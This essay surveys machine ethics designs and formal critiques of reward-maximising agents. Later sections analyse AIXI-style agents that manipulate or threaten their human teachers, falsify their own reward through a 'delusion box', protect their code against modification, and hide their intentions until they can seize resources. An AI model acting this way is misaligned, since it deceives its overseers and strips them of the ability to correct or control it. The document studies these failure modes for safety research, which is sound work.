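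Five ethicists answered 28 questions from four fields to test GenEth's rules. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%, and a majority agreed with the program on every question. This result probably overstates how well the rules extend to new cases, because 60% of the questions came from the training data and one of the ethicists, who agreed with the program every time, worked on the project. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. The ethicist who agreed least gave the same answer as the program on 21 of the 28 questions.

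Some critics objected to any reliance on expert agreement. By 2018 they were arguing that professional ethicists' intuitions differ little from other people's, and that machine ethics defeats its own purpose if it tries to avoid human error by copying human judgement. The Andersons were vulnerable to the second argument because they had written in Scientific American that emotion and favouritism often make people "less than ideal ethical decision makers".

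The Andersons' position in 2014 suggests a partial answer. They claimed only that ethicists agree about many particular cases, and thought people more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. They said a machine should not make decisions where ethicists really disagree. An expert considering a clear case at leisure may also judge better than a tired driver, so it is reasonable to use human judgement to reduce human error. But this doesn't show that the experts are right when they agree. The Andersons named no critic on this question in 2014. In 2018, they still based GenEth on "a consensus of ethicists".

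### A machine that applies Kant's test

Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, in its first formulation, tells people to act only on a maxim that they could will everyone to follow. A maxim is a personal rule, such as "When I need money, I will borrow it and falsely promise to repay it." In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), the philosopher Thomas Powers examined whether a computer could run this test. He argued that a theory of this kind suits machines because it produces rules for action, and computers can process rules.

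To test the maxim about borrowing money on a false promise, a machine would replace "I" with "everyone" and look for a contradiction. It would find one only if it also knew that people stop believing promises once everyone breaks them, so nobody would lend and the false promise would achieve nothing. The machine therefore needs a fair amount of knowledge about people before Kant's test is useful.

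Powers considered three versions of the test. In the first, the machine checks for consistency and deduces actions from facts. In the second, it uses rules that allow exceptions, so a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, it could assume that lenders believe promises, then drop that assumption when it reasons about a world of liars. In the third, which resembles the way people revise their beliefs, it checks whether a new maxim coheres with what it already accepts.

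In his 2005 symposium paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers himself warned that the consistency test might be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. He also noted that the machine might need reasoning in which new facts cancel old conclusions. The richer versions of 2006 developed these doubts but only partly removed them. A liar could still offer the maxim "Anyone with my exact name and birthday may break a promise today", which everyone could follow without much damage to promising.

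Ryan Tonkens raised a different kind of objection in 2009, arguing that Kant's ethics would condemn the making of a Kantian machine, even one that passed every test. White sets out the argument in detail in *Autonomous Reboot*. For Kant, a moral agent must be rational and free, and a free agent can choose to do wrong. But Tonkens thought machine ethicists want a machine that always acts ethically, so they will give it rules it cannot break. Such a machine isn't free, and its good behaviour has no moral worth in Kant's sense.

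Tonkens argued that building a free and rational machine would create a worse problem. Engineers would presumably have built it to serve their own purposes, so they would be treating it merely as a means, which Kant forbids. The machine would also deserve dignity, respect and an equal place among moral agents, and Tonkens assumed that machine ethicists did not want to grant it any of these.

Powers doesn't seem to have answered Tonkens by name, but *Adaptation of Programmed Constraints* (Powers, 2011) works as an indirect reply. In it, he proposed that designers add ethical constraints step by step as computers acquire new abilities, and suggested that designers could "circumvent broader philosophical questions" about intelligence and autonomy. White describes this approach as focusing on whether an act is right, regardless of whether a person or a machine performs it, and criticises it for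 reducing morality to following rules that somebody else wrote.

The 2011 approach avoids the first half of Tonkens's dilemma, since a machine that keeps within constraints need not be free, but it gives up the claim that the machine is a moral agent of Kant's kind. Two years later, Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, argued that computers could be genuine moral agents. They would need internal states of their own, such as beliefs and goals, that cause their actions, but they would not need consciousness. This view makes the second half of the dilemma more pressing, because building a moral agent as a tool needs a justification.

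Neither paper should count as an admission. The abstract of the 2011 paper doesn't mention Tonkens, and in the 2013 paper Powers traced some of his views on computer agency to a 2004 conference talk, well before the criticism. A publication list for Powers shows that the Kantian paper was reprinted in 2016, so he had presumably not disowned it.

Other philosophers took up the challenge. White accepted the demanding half of it, arguing that people would have to give human rights to the right kind of machine and are even obliged to create fully autonomous ones. Sanwoolu made the easier argument in 2025 that a machine can follow Kantian principles without being a moral agent in Kant's sense. That seems the better defence of the 2006 proposal, because a program could screen maxims without having a free will, just as a calculator is useful without understanding arithmetic. Tonkens's objection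 is serious only for designers who also want their machine to deserve moral credit.

### Guarini's neural network

The philosopher Marcello Guarini used a neural network instead of rules. In a 2006 paper, he trained it on descriptions of killing and of allowing someone to die. According to Anderson and Anderson, the network classified each act as acceptable or unacceptable depending on its motive and consequences. For example, killing in self-defence might be labelled "acceptable" and killing for money "unacceptable".

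Guarini used neural networks to test an idea about human moral judgement. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles, and had suggested that neural networks might show how this is possible. If a network could learn from labelled cases and then sort new ones sensibly, without anyone giving it a principle, Dancy's view would gain some support. Guarini found that a network could do this to some extent.

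Guarini doubted that his network could do everything people do, because people also change their minds about old cases. Someone who approves of diverting a runaway tram to save five lives, but not of a doctor who kills for organs, may look for the difference between the two cases and then apply it to others. Guarini argued that principles best explain this sort of reclassification. His network could not reflect on its own verdicts, and its classifications would change only if somebody retrained it.

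He published this doubt along with the design, so it wasn't a response to an outside critic. Muehlhauser and Helm worried in 2012 about a different fault, that a machine trained on moral cases might learn an accidental pattern, as the network in the tank story did. If the killer in every acceptable killing in the training set happened to be called Jill, a network could fit all the labels by learning that Jill may kill people.

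Muehlhauser and Helm's objection is sound, but it matters much less for Guarini's purpose than for theirs. He wanted to know whether moral classification is possible without principles, and if his network had learned an accidental pattern, the experiment would have failed. They were asking whether anyone could trust such a network to guide a superintelligence, which Guarini had not proposed. No reply from him is known, and he may have seen no need for one.

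The Andersons also objected in 2014 that some statistical learners are almost useless for explaining a decision, whereas a user of GenEth can trace each condition in a rule back to the case that produced it. GenEth can still learn a bad rule, as the example of the swerving car shows, but a reader can find the fault by reading the rule, which is much harder to do with the connection strengths of a neural network.

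### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a system to keep armed robots within the laws of war. The US Army funded the work, which he described in a technical report in 2007 and a book in 2009. He thought robots might eventually behave better than soldiers because they feel no anger or fear and don't need to shoot first to protect themselves. He often cited an Army survey from Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect.

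The main part of the design is the "ethical governor", named after the device that limits the speed of a steam engine. Before a weapon can fire, the governor checks any lethal action that the rest of the robot proposes. Arkin expressed the laws of war and the rules for a particular mission as prohibitions and obligations. The robot may fire only if doing so would break no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it.

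| What the robot detects | Does a prohibition apply? | Does an obligation apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fighters in open country, covered by its orders | No | Yes | Go on to the check on civilian harm |
| The same fighters at a funeral in a cemetery | Yes | Yes | Hold fire |
| Armed people whom its orders do not cover | No | No | Hold fire |

Arkin simulated a version of the cemetery case, which came from Afghanistan in 2006, when American forces watched Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral and did not attack. If the robot passes the first check, the governor searches the available weapons and aiming points for a combination that achieves the military purpose with acceptably low harm to civilians. If it finds none, the robot holds its fire. A separate component keeps a score that Arkin called guilt, which rises when an attack does more damage than the robot predicted. Once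 the score is high enough, the robot loses the use of some or all of its weapons.

Some of the doubts came from within machine ethics. In a December post, the blog Moral Machines (2008) said it was not advocating teaching robots the rules of war, even as a practical approach for the battlefield. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, became Arkin's most persistent critic. He argued that no robot could reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, and that better cameras would not be enough, because the law gives no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. He also argued that deciding whether civilian deaths are proportionate to a military gain requires human judgement. He objected to words such as "ethical" and "guilt", fearing they would persuade people that the machines understood what they were doing.

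His first point concerns the governor's inputs, and a simple calculation shows how much depends on them. Suppose a robot watches a town with 100 civilians and two fighters, recognises both fighters, and mistakes 5% of the civilians for fighters. It then has seven targets, five of them civilians. The governor would apply its prohibitions perfectly and still let the robot fire on any of the seven, as long as the robot detected nobody else nearby. MedEthEx has the same weakness, but a doctor enters the scores and can ignore the answer.

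In 2011 the philosopher Andreas Matthias denied that a governor exercises moral control by enforcing the laws of war and a commander's rules of engagement, because an act can satisfy both and still be wrong. White later made a related objection in Kant's terms, calling a "moral governor" a near contradiction because an agent under such control isn't autonomous. An army could accept both objections and still want the governor, since a robot that obeys the law is better than one that doesn't. But it would have to defend the governor as a legal safeguard and stop calling it "ethical". The army would also write the mission rules, and because it benefits from the robot's attacks, it might have an incentive to loosen them.

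Arkin answered the argument about civilians mainly by changing the standard of comparison. Soldiers also mistake civilians for fighters, so he thought a robot need only do better than they do, and he expected that research might make this possible. He rejected Sharkey's conclusion but accepted much of his premise, acknowledging that recognising targets, and people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, remained a hard unsolved problem. He proposed using such robots only alongside human soldiers and in narrow roles, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers.

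In 2013 Arkin went further and supported a moratorium on deploying lethal autonomous robots until they could meet international standards. He still thought an outright ban was premature, because it would also rule out machines that might one day save civilian lives. In supporting the moratorium he cited a report published that year by Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, so the concession can be traced more clearly to Heyns than to Sharkey or Matthias. The governor's basic logic did not change, but Arkin had conceded that nobody should yet trust a robot to identify targets for it.

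## 2005 to 2011: mathematical objections to reward-seeking agents

Arkin's critics used examples such as misidentified civilians, and Yudkowsky had used mannequins and smiley faces. A designer can answer such objections by dealing with the example, as Hibbard did when he explained why a drug wouldn't count as real happiness. Between 2005 and 2011, a few computer scientists began using equations to raise objections that applied to whole classes of machine. Hibbard later described much of the earlier work, including papers of his own, as "closely reasoned but not mathematical".

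Yudkowsky had seen the advantage of an exact target in 2006, when he told Hibbard that he would rather have criticised AIXI.

### How AIXI chooses

In the notation used earlier for Hibbard's agents, an agent with history $h$ that is considering an action $a$ needs a probability $\rho(o \mid ha)$ for each observation $o$ that might come next. Marcus Hutter found a way to supply these probabilities without telling the agent anything about its surroundings. He treated the environment as a computer program that reads the agent's actions and prints its observations. The agent considers every program that would have printed exactly what it has observed, and gives a program $q$ half as much weight for each extra bit of its length $|q|$:

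$$\rho(h) = \sum_{q \text{ fits } h} 2^{-|q|}, \qquad \rho(o \mid ha) = \frac{\rho(hao)}{\rho(h)}.$$

Suppose only two programs fit a sweeping robot's history. The first, 10 bits long, gives a reward whenever the floor is clean. The second, 12 bits long, gives a reward whenever the camera picture shows no dirt. (Real programs would be far longer.) Both fit because the robot has never covered its lens. Their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-12}$, so the robot gives the first a probability of 80% and the second 20%. It could find out which is right by covering the lens once over a dirty floor.

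The agent then takes the action with the highest value, as before, except that a more general weight $w$ replaces the discount $\gamma$:

$$v(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_a v(ha).$$

Here $w(t,|h|)$ is the weight the agent gives at time $t$ to utility at step $|h|$. For example, $w$ can be a steady discount, or it can give equal weight to the next thousand steps and zero weight to the rest.

AIXI is the agent that uses Hutter's probabilities and whose utility is the latest reward. Nobody can build it, because no computer could finish working out which programs fit. But Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gave what he called strong arguments that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. This made it a useful target for critics, because nobody could dismiss it as absurdly unintelligent, the way Hibbard had dismissed the smiley-face machine.

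### Hutter's remark about teachers

Hutter expected people to supply the rewards, since "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Near the end of the same report, he raised the problem that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its reward by psychologically manipulating or threatening its human "teachers". He repeated the remark on pages 238 and 239 of his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. He apparently added it after his first report on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), since the closing discussion there covers many of the same topics but does not include it. He named no critic who had suggested it.

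Hutter called this a general sociological problem that had "nothing specifically to do with AIXI", because anything more intelligent than people can manipulate them. He was right that such an agent would be able to manipulate people, but it would also need a motive. A superhuman chess program with no interest in its owner's opinion has no reason to threaten him, while AIXI has one whenever a threat would bring more reward than doing the work.

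Hutter also considered an agent with no people to manipulate, whose rewards serve to keep it alive. Such an agent might hack directly into its own reward signal, but he thought it would probably resist, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. He raised this objection to his own design and partly answered it in one paragraph, without equations.

### Would a machine keep its goal?

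Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves from harm and try to acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. If he was right, a machine could do harm even if its goal was harmless.

Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, described a machine for which the point about goals holds almost by definition. His "Gödel machine" starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and a list of axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite yields more utility than leaving the code alone. The utility of leaving the code alone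 includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine doesn't simply adopt the first small improvement.

Suppose such a machine gets a point for every room it cleans and expects to clean 300 this year. A programmer offers a rewrite that would give it points for painting rooms instead, and it would then clean only 5. To accept the rewrite, the machine would have to prove that 5 is more than 300. Yudkowsky had put the same argument to Hibbard in December 2002, but now it applied to a machine with an exact description.

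Schmidhuber noted that Gödel's theorem limits the guarantee, since the machine may be unable to prove that some improvements are useful and must ignore those. The argument also permits some changes of goal. Omohundro allowed that some exceptional systems would want to modify their utility functions, and *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives an example. A weak machine that wants only paperclips expects that its programmers may switch it off. It could promise to look after their welfare, but they can predict that it would break the promise once it was safe. If they can see its utility function, it does better to change the function so that it actually cares about them. A Gödel machine could also make this change if it could prove that doing so would lead to more paperclips.

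Hibbard objected in 2012 to the word "drives". The equations contain only a utility function, a model of the environment and a choice of actions, so he preferred the term "unintended instrumental actions". A machine built to calculate pi might take people's resources to build more computers, but a machine whose utility rises with human health and well-being would lower its utility by taking them. This is a fair correction, because it replaces a general warning with a claim that can be checked for a particular utility function, though it also means that avoiding such actions depends entirely on getting that function right.

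Omohundro claims that machines will protect their measurement of utility from corruption, but what counts as corruption depends on how utility is defined. A robot whose utility is the cleanliness of the floor should keep its lens clear, because a covered lens gives it false information. But if its utility is the reward signal, and covering the lens produces a steady reward, then the cover doesn't count as corruption and the robot would protect it, even from its owner.

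### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formulated this problem mathematically in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, presented at a conference on artificial general intelligence in August 2011. Ring worked at IDSIA, the Swiss laboratory where Hutter had written his report. The paper begins with a familiar kind of failure, in which a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles soon learns to drive in circles. Ring and Orseau then asked what happens if an agent can alter its own observations, which almost any real-world agent could eventually learn to do.

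They split the environment in two. An inner environment produces the true observation $o^e$, which passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. Part of each action is a small program $d$ that the box runs, so the agent observes

$$o = d(o^e).$$

At first $d$ changes nothing. The agent isn't told that the box exists and has to discover it by exploring, as the sweeping robot would discover what happens when it covers the lens.

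Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to the existence of the box, and $r$ the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Using the box is worth at least $P$, because if the box exists the agent can set its reward to 1 at every step. Not using it is worth at most

$$rP + (1-P),$$

which generously assumes a perfect reward of 1 for honest work if there is no box. The first figure exceeds the second once

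$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If honest work earns an average of 0.6, this threshold is $1/1.4$, or about 0.71.

| Probability of the box, $P$ | Using it is worth at least | Not using it is worth at most | Must the agent use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.92 | Not shown |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.76 | Not shown |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.62 | Yes |

The agent may well use the box below the threshold, because the bounds are loose there. For example, if the agent could earn 0.6 without using the box, whether or not the box existed, it would use the box at any probability above 0.6.

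Rewarding the agent more for honest work raises the threshold, to about 0.91 when $r$ is 0.9. But this is a weak defence, because $P$ approaches 1 as the agent learns how its sensors work. An agent that is 99% sure of the box will use it whenever the reward for honest work is less than about 0.99. More intelligence makes the problem worse, since a better learner finds the box sooner. Hibbard had hoped in 2003 that a better model of the world would lead a machine away from empty stimulation, but the calculation suggests the opposite for a pure reward maximiser.

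### Which agents use it

Ring and Orseau compared four agents with the same equations and different utilities.

| Agent | What it gets utility for | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward | Yes, to set its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
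| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Not constantly, because the box's output teaches it little |

The goal-seeking agent will use the box even when $P$ is very small, because its utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose it needs 10 steps to achieve its goal without the box, but a string of 3 observations would make the goal appear to be met. By the same method, it will use the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%.

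The knowledge-seeking agent has utility $-\rho(h)$, which rises as it eliminates programs that might describe its environment. The box can't reveal much about the world outside when it runs a program that the agent wrote. Ring and Orseau concluded that this agent might be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, because it alone behaves as its designers intended. But they were judging whether an agent deludes itself, not whether it is safe. An agent whose only goal is to learn has no reason to leave people alone if it could learn more by experimenting on them.

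Ring and Orseau acknowledged that these arguments are not complete proofs. They offered "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, with proofs where they could. They assumed that the agent had explored enough to make $P$ as high as the argument needs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covered a version that already knows its environment, and they only expected the learning version to behave similarly. The case against the reinforcement learner is the most secure because it needs little more than the inequality above.

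Their result is also narrower than it first seems. Hibbard pointed out that the self-deluding agents' utility functions depend only on observations. Such a function ignores the agent's actions, so it can't penalise the agent for programming the box. Hibbard soon used this gap to design agents with model-based utility functions, which compute utility from a learned model of the world.

### Delusion and survival

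Ring and Orseau's second result explains why an agent that did nothing but give itself perfect rewards could be dangerous as well as useless. They let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die, and compared the reinforcement learner with an agent whose only goal is to keep its original code intact.

They simplified the case so that the agent either keeps its code or becomes a "simpleton" that always repeats one action and receives no reward. With the box, the agent gets a reward of 1 while its code is intact and 0 once it has changed. The survival agent gets utility in exactly the same circumstances, so the best strategy is the same for both, and a machine built to earn rewards for some task ends up protecting its own code instead.

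Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner differs from the drug user in Hutter's comparison. A user of hard drugs damages the judgement needed to stay alive, but the learner, they noted, keeps its ability to reason and to receive information. It falsifies only the reward part of its observation, so it can still see a threat coming. In the simplified case, they assumed that the unaltered part also contains the information about the true reward. Hutter's argument could still hold for an agent that learns of danger only through its reward, such as a robot whose low battery registers only as a falling reward. A designer could hardly rely on that, since a capable robot would soon find another way to check its battery.

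*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still uses the argument, comparing a reinforcement learner to a grizzly bear that does tricks for fish until it understands where the fish come from. A machine that understood where its reward came from would want electricity and spare parts indefinitely, which might require control over much of the human economy. It would also have a reason to hide its intentions until it could tamper with its reward safely. Ring and Orseau had already listed hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways a deluded goal-seeking agent might make itself safe, although their equations include no economy or people.

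### Dewey's alternative to reward

Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning what to value* (2011), presented at the same conference, that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents that maximise expected reward, and that such agents will often work against people, who do not share that goal. The designer of the sweeping robot may set it up so that rewards follow clean floors, but a powerful enough agent can change that setup. Ring and Orseau gave their agent a special device for falsifying its observations, whereas Dewey's agent could act on anything in its environment that affected its reward.

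He proposed a value learner, an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and learns about it from evidence. The designer supplies a set of candidate functions $U$ and a rule for how probable each one is, given what the agent has observed. After a history $h$, the agent chooses

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid ha) \sum_U P(U \mid h')\, U(h'),$$

where $h'$ is a complete history that might follow. The agent scores each possible future by every candidate function, weights the scores by how probable each function would be after everything observed in that future, and then averages over the futures.

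Suppose a robot finds small pieces of cardboard on the kitchen floor. It thinks there is a 70% chance that its owner wants them gone and a 30% chance that they belong to an unfinished jigsaw.

| Plan | Score if they are rubbish | Score if they are a jigsaw | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep now | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Leave them | 0.4 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Ask, then do what the owner wants | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

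The third row subtracts 0.05 for the delay and assumes that the owner answers truthfully. The robot asks because the answer will be evidence about which function is right. A reward maximiser might also ask if a correct guess earned a reward. But if both agents could press the reward button themselves, only the reward maximiser would gain by doing so, because pressing it would give the value learner no evidence about the jigsaw.

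That last step requires the designer to have defined evidence properly. If the rule for $P(U \mid h')$ counts every button press as a sign of the owner's approval, the value learner may press the button too. Yudkowsky's 2001 design also treated the goal as a hypothesis, and his warning about a machine that ends up pursuing keystrokes applies here. Dewey's formula shows where the difficulty lies but doesn't provide the rule. Critics soon found further problems with value learning. One was that an agent might manipulate the process by which it learns its values, a danger Armstrong set out to remove in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015).

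Dewey's paper may have changed in response to a critic. In April 2011, Tyler (2011) posted a link to a draft in an online discussion group, where Curt Welch complained that Dewey had written an entire paper about reinforcement-learning machines without once using the term. Welch did agree with an appendix arguing that extremely intelligent reward maximisers behave badly. The abstract of the published version uses the term and makes the argument against reinforcement learning central. The only evidence that Welch's complaint led to the change is that it came first, and a conference referee could easily have made the same complaint.

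### How Hutter responded

In a 2012 reply to Holden Karnofsky, Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had realised, after talking with people from the Singularity Institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. A reader emailed Hutter about this and reported his answer: "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." Yudkowsky agreed that the denial should be public. He thought Hutter had probably forgotten being persuaded, but acknowledged that his own memory might be wrong. The supposed admission is therefore weak evidence.

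In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter listed questions that he described as mostly still open, including whether AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teachers. He cited Ring and Orseau's paper among the work on these questions. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he suggested that many of the answers depend on the agent's upbringing, and added that mathematicians can analyse such questions because AIXI is completely formal.

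Hutter later accepted much more of the criticism. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, listed delusion boxes among the sources of misalignment and suggested ways to remove each source. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which Hutter wrote with Michael Cohen and Badri Vellambi, describes AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" and cites Ring and Orseau for it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, reviewed the arguments that AIXI would seek power over people, then presented a variant that learns not to. Hutter had in effect admitted the problem and then proposed a repair, and the citation of Ring and Orseau makes it unusually clear which criticism he had accepted, about nine years after they made it.

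### What the equations left out

Because of the equations, defenders of AIXI could not use two replies that Hibbard had made to Yudkowsky. They could not say that the critic had assumed a poor implementation, because the critic had used the published definition, or that a more intelligent machine would know better. They could still dispute an assumption, such as the one about how the agent learns of danger, but they had to say which assumption was wrong and what would follow without it.

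However, the results applied to an ideal agent that nobody could build. A real program trained on rewards may only acquire habits that happened to earn them, and the equations don't show that it will look for a delusion box. AIXI was also a less natural ideal than Hutter had hoped, because it relies on the length of programs, which depends on the programming language. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically. They concluded that this undermined existing claims that AIXI is optimal.

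The delusion box also leaves out the people who give the rewards. It lets an agent falsify what it observes, but the agent in Hutter's remark frightens its teachers into rewarding it and observes those rewards correctly. Preventing self-delusion would not stop this. It also would not stop a machine built to Hibbard's 2001 design, which could earn its reward by making people easier to satisfy and then observing them accurately. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) called this problem "corrupting the reward generator", cited both Hutter's two pages and Dewey's paper, and connected the problem with his own early proposal.

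## 2011 to 2012: utility computed from a learned model of the world

Ring and Orseau presented the delusion box in August 2011, and on 1 September Hibbard submitted *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012), which proposed a way round it. Hibbard accepted that an agent will falsify its observations if its utility depends only on them, and he suggested computing utility from the agent's own model of the world instead. He was responding to Orseau, Ring and Dewey, whom he named in the first sentence of his abstract, and he thanked Orseau for helpful discussions.

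Hibbard got the idea from thinking about his dogs. He could neither see nor hear them, but he judged that they were reasonably happy because he believed they were resting in the kitchen. He was relying on a mental model of the house, built from earlier observations. A film on television showed him false scenes, but it didn't mislead him about the real world because he knew it was a film. He wanted an agent that would treat its own falsified observations the same way.

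### The two steps

First, the agent looks for the program that best explains its history. The candidates are programs with some chance built in, and the agent picks

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ would produce the observations in the history $h$, given the actions in it. The weight $\rho(q)$ is $2^{-|q|}$, as in AIXI. In Hibbard's illustration, a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. If the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1, then $P(h \mid q)$ for this program is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$. For a program that simulates a fair coin, it is 0.125, so the agent would prefer the fair-coin program if that program were even one bit shorter.

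Second, the agent computes utility from the internal states of the chosen program, $q_0 = \lambda(h)$. It can't be sure what those states are, so it averages over the possibilities:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z),$$

where $z$ is one possible history of the program's internal states.

Suppose the sweeping robot has learned a model with a variable for whether the floor is clean, and its utility is 1 if the floor is clean and 0 if not. The formula then reduces to the probability that the floor is clean. Sweeping might raise this probability from 0.1 to 0.95. Sticking a photograph of a clean floor over the lens leaves it at 0.1. The history includes the robot's actions as well as its observations, so the model can predict that this action changes the camera's image but not the floor.

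The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned a model of the world. Hibbard's solution was to write a specification that the agent later matches to something in its model. For example, the utility might be 1 when John Smith is healthy, and the specification would identify him by his name, address and some photographs. The agent would spend a training period learning how the world works and then switch to this function.

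This approach requires the designer to know something about the world. In chess, the designer knows everything and can program the model in advance. In the physical world, the designer knows that there are people, buildings and so on, and can describe them. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can't write a specification, but Hibbard argued that rewards would be no easier to arrange in that case, because an environment can reliably reward the right behavior only if somebody already knows a good deal about it.

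### A coin toss every four steps

Hibbard tested the idea on two tiny artificial worlds. One of them contains a single bit. Every fourth step, a coin toss sets the bit to true or false, and it keeps that value until the next toss. The agent can observe the bit and earns a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value. It also has a simple delusion box, a switch that replaces its observation with any value it chooses.

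During training, the agent can learn that the bit and its observation of the bit differ. If it falsifies the observation for a step or two between tosses and then stops, it observes the old value again, so something outside the agent must have stored that value. The specification refers to the bit itself, so falsifying the observation does not make a prediction right.

| Step | What happens to the bit | Expected utility if the agent watches | Expected utility if it always falsifies |
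|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The world tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | It keeps its value | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | It keeps its value | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | It keeps its value | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The figure of 0.875 assumes that the agent sees the current value before it predicts the next one. In Hibbard's general equations, the agent acts before it receives that step's observation. With that timing, it would learn the result of each toss one step too late and average 0.75, still better than 0.5.

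A more serious qualification is that the agent needs only one honest observation in every four. Once it has seen the result of a toss, it knows the bit's value until the next one, so it could falsify the other three observations without losing anything. The example therefore rules out permanent but not frequent self-delusion.

### A bit the agent never sees

Hibbard's other world closes this gap. It has three bits, and the agent can observe the first and third. The agent's utility is 1 when its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise. At each step, the hidden bit takes the first bit's previous value, and the third bit takes the hidden bit's previous value. The first bit becomes true if exactly one of the other two was true on the previous step, except that the world reverses this result 1% of the time.

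Apart from these reversals, the visible bits usually repeat a sequence of seven steps. Two bits have only four combinations, too few to keep track of seven steps, so the agent can infer that there is a third bit. Hibbard wrote a short program to try 1,458 candidate rules of the simplest suitable form, and only the true rule fitted.

The hidden bit always equals what the first bit was one step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can get a utility of 1 every time. If it falsifies its observations for one step, its next guess is only 99% likely to be right, because it may have missed a reversal. That probability falls to 96% after seven such steps and to about 72% after seventy. Every falsified observation lowers the agent's expected utility, and Hibbard proved that an agent with the correct model would not use the box.

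In both worlds the agent gets utility for guessing correctly, so information is valuable by design, and the agent's actions affect only its own observations. A floor-cleaning robot would have less reason to look, since looking helps only when it might change where the robot sweeps. The examples also can't show what an agent would do to the world, or to the people in it, to raise its utility without manipulating its observations.

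### Would the agent rewrite its goal?

An agent that won't use the delusion box might still rewrite its utility function and then delude itself. To examine this, Hibbard let the agent's policy, the rule that chooses its actions, also choose the policy it will follow at the next step. The value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha'),$$

where $a'$ and $\pi'$ are the action and the next policy that $\pi$ chooses after $h$. The function $u$ is the agent's present one throughout, so a rewrite that would make the agent neglect its present goal counts as a loss, as it does for Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

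Hibbard's proof is by contradiction. The agent's policy, $\pi^*$, chooses the best available pair of action and next policy after every history. Suppose that at some point the agent would do strictly better by switching to another policy. Then the other policy must do strictly better than $\pi^*$ after some observation. But $\pi^*$ also chooses the best pair after that observation, so no other policy can do better.

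The proof needs three assumptions:

- The discount $\gamma$ stays constant.
- The environment can neither read nor change the agent's program.
- The agent switches policy only for a strict improvement, so it keeps its present policy in a tie.

The assumption about the environment excludes the case Ring and Orseau had used to show that a deluded agent would fight for survival. The result also does not depend on models of the world, as Hibbard pointed out, and it would protect a reward maximiser's function as firmly as a better one.

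The rule about ties matters more than it seems. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compared three kinds of agent that can rewrite themselves.

| Agent | How it judges the future | Whose actions it expects | Does it rewrite itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | Those of its present or future policy | Yes, so that everything gets full utility |
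| Ignorant | By its present function | Those of its present policy | It is indifferent, so it may do so by accident |
| Realistic | By its present function | Those of the policy it will have then | Only in harmless ways |

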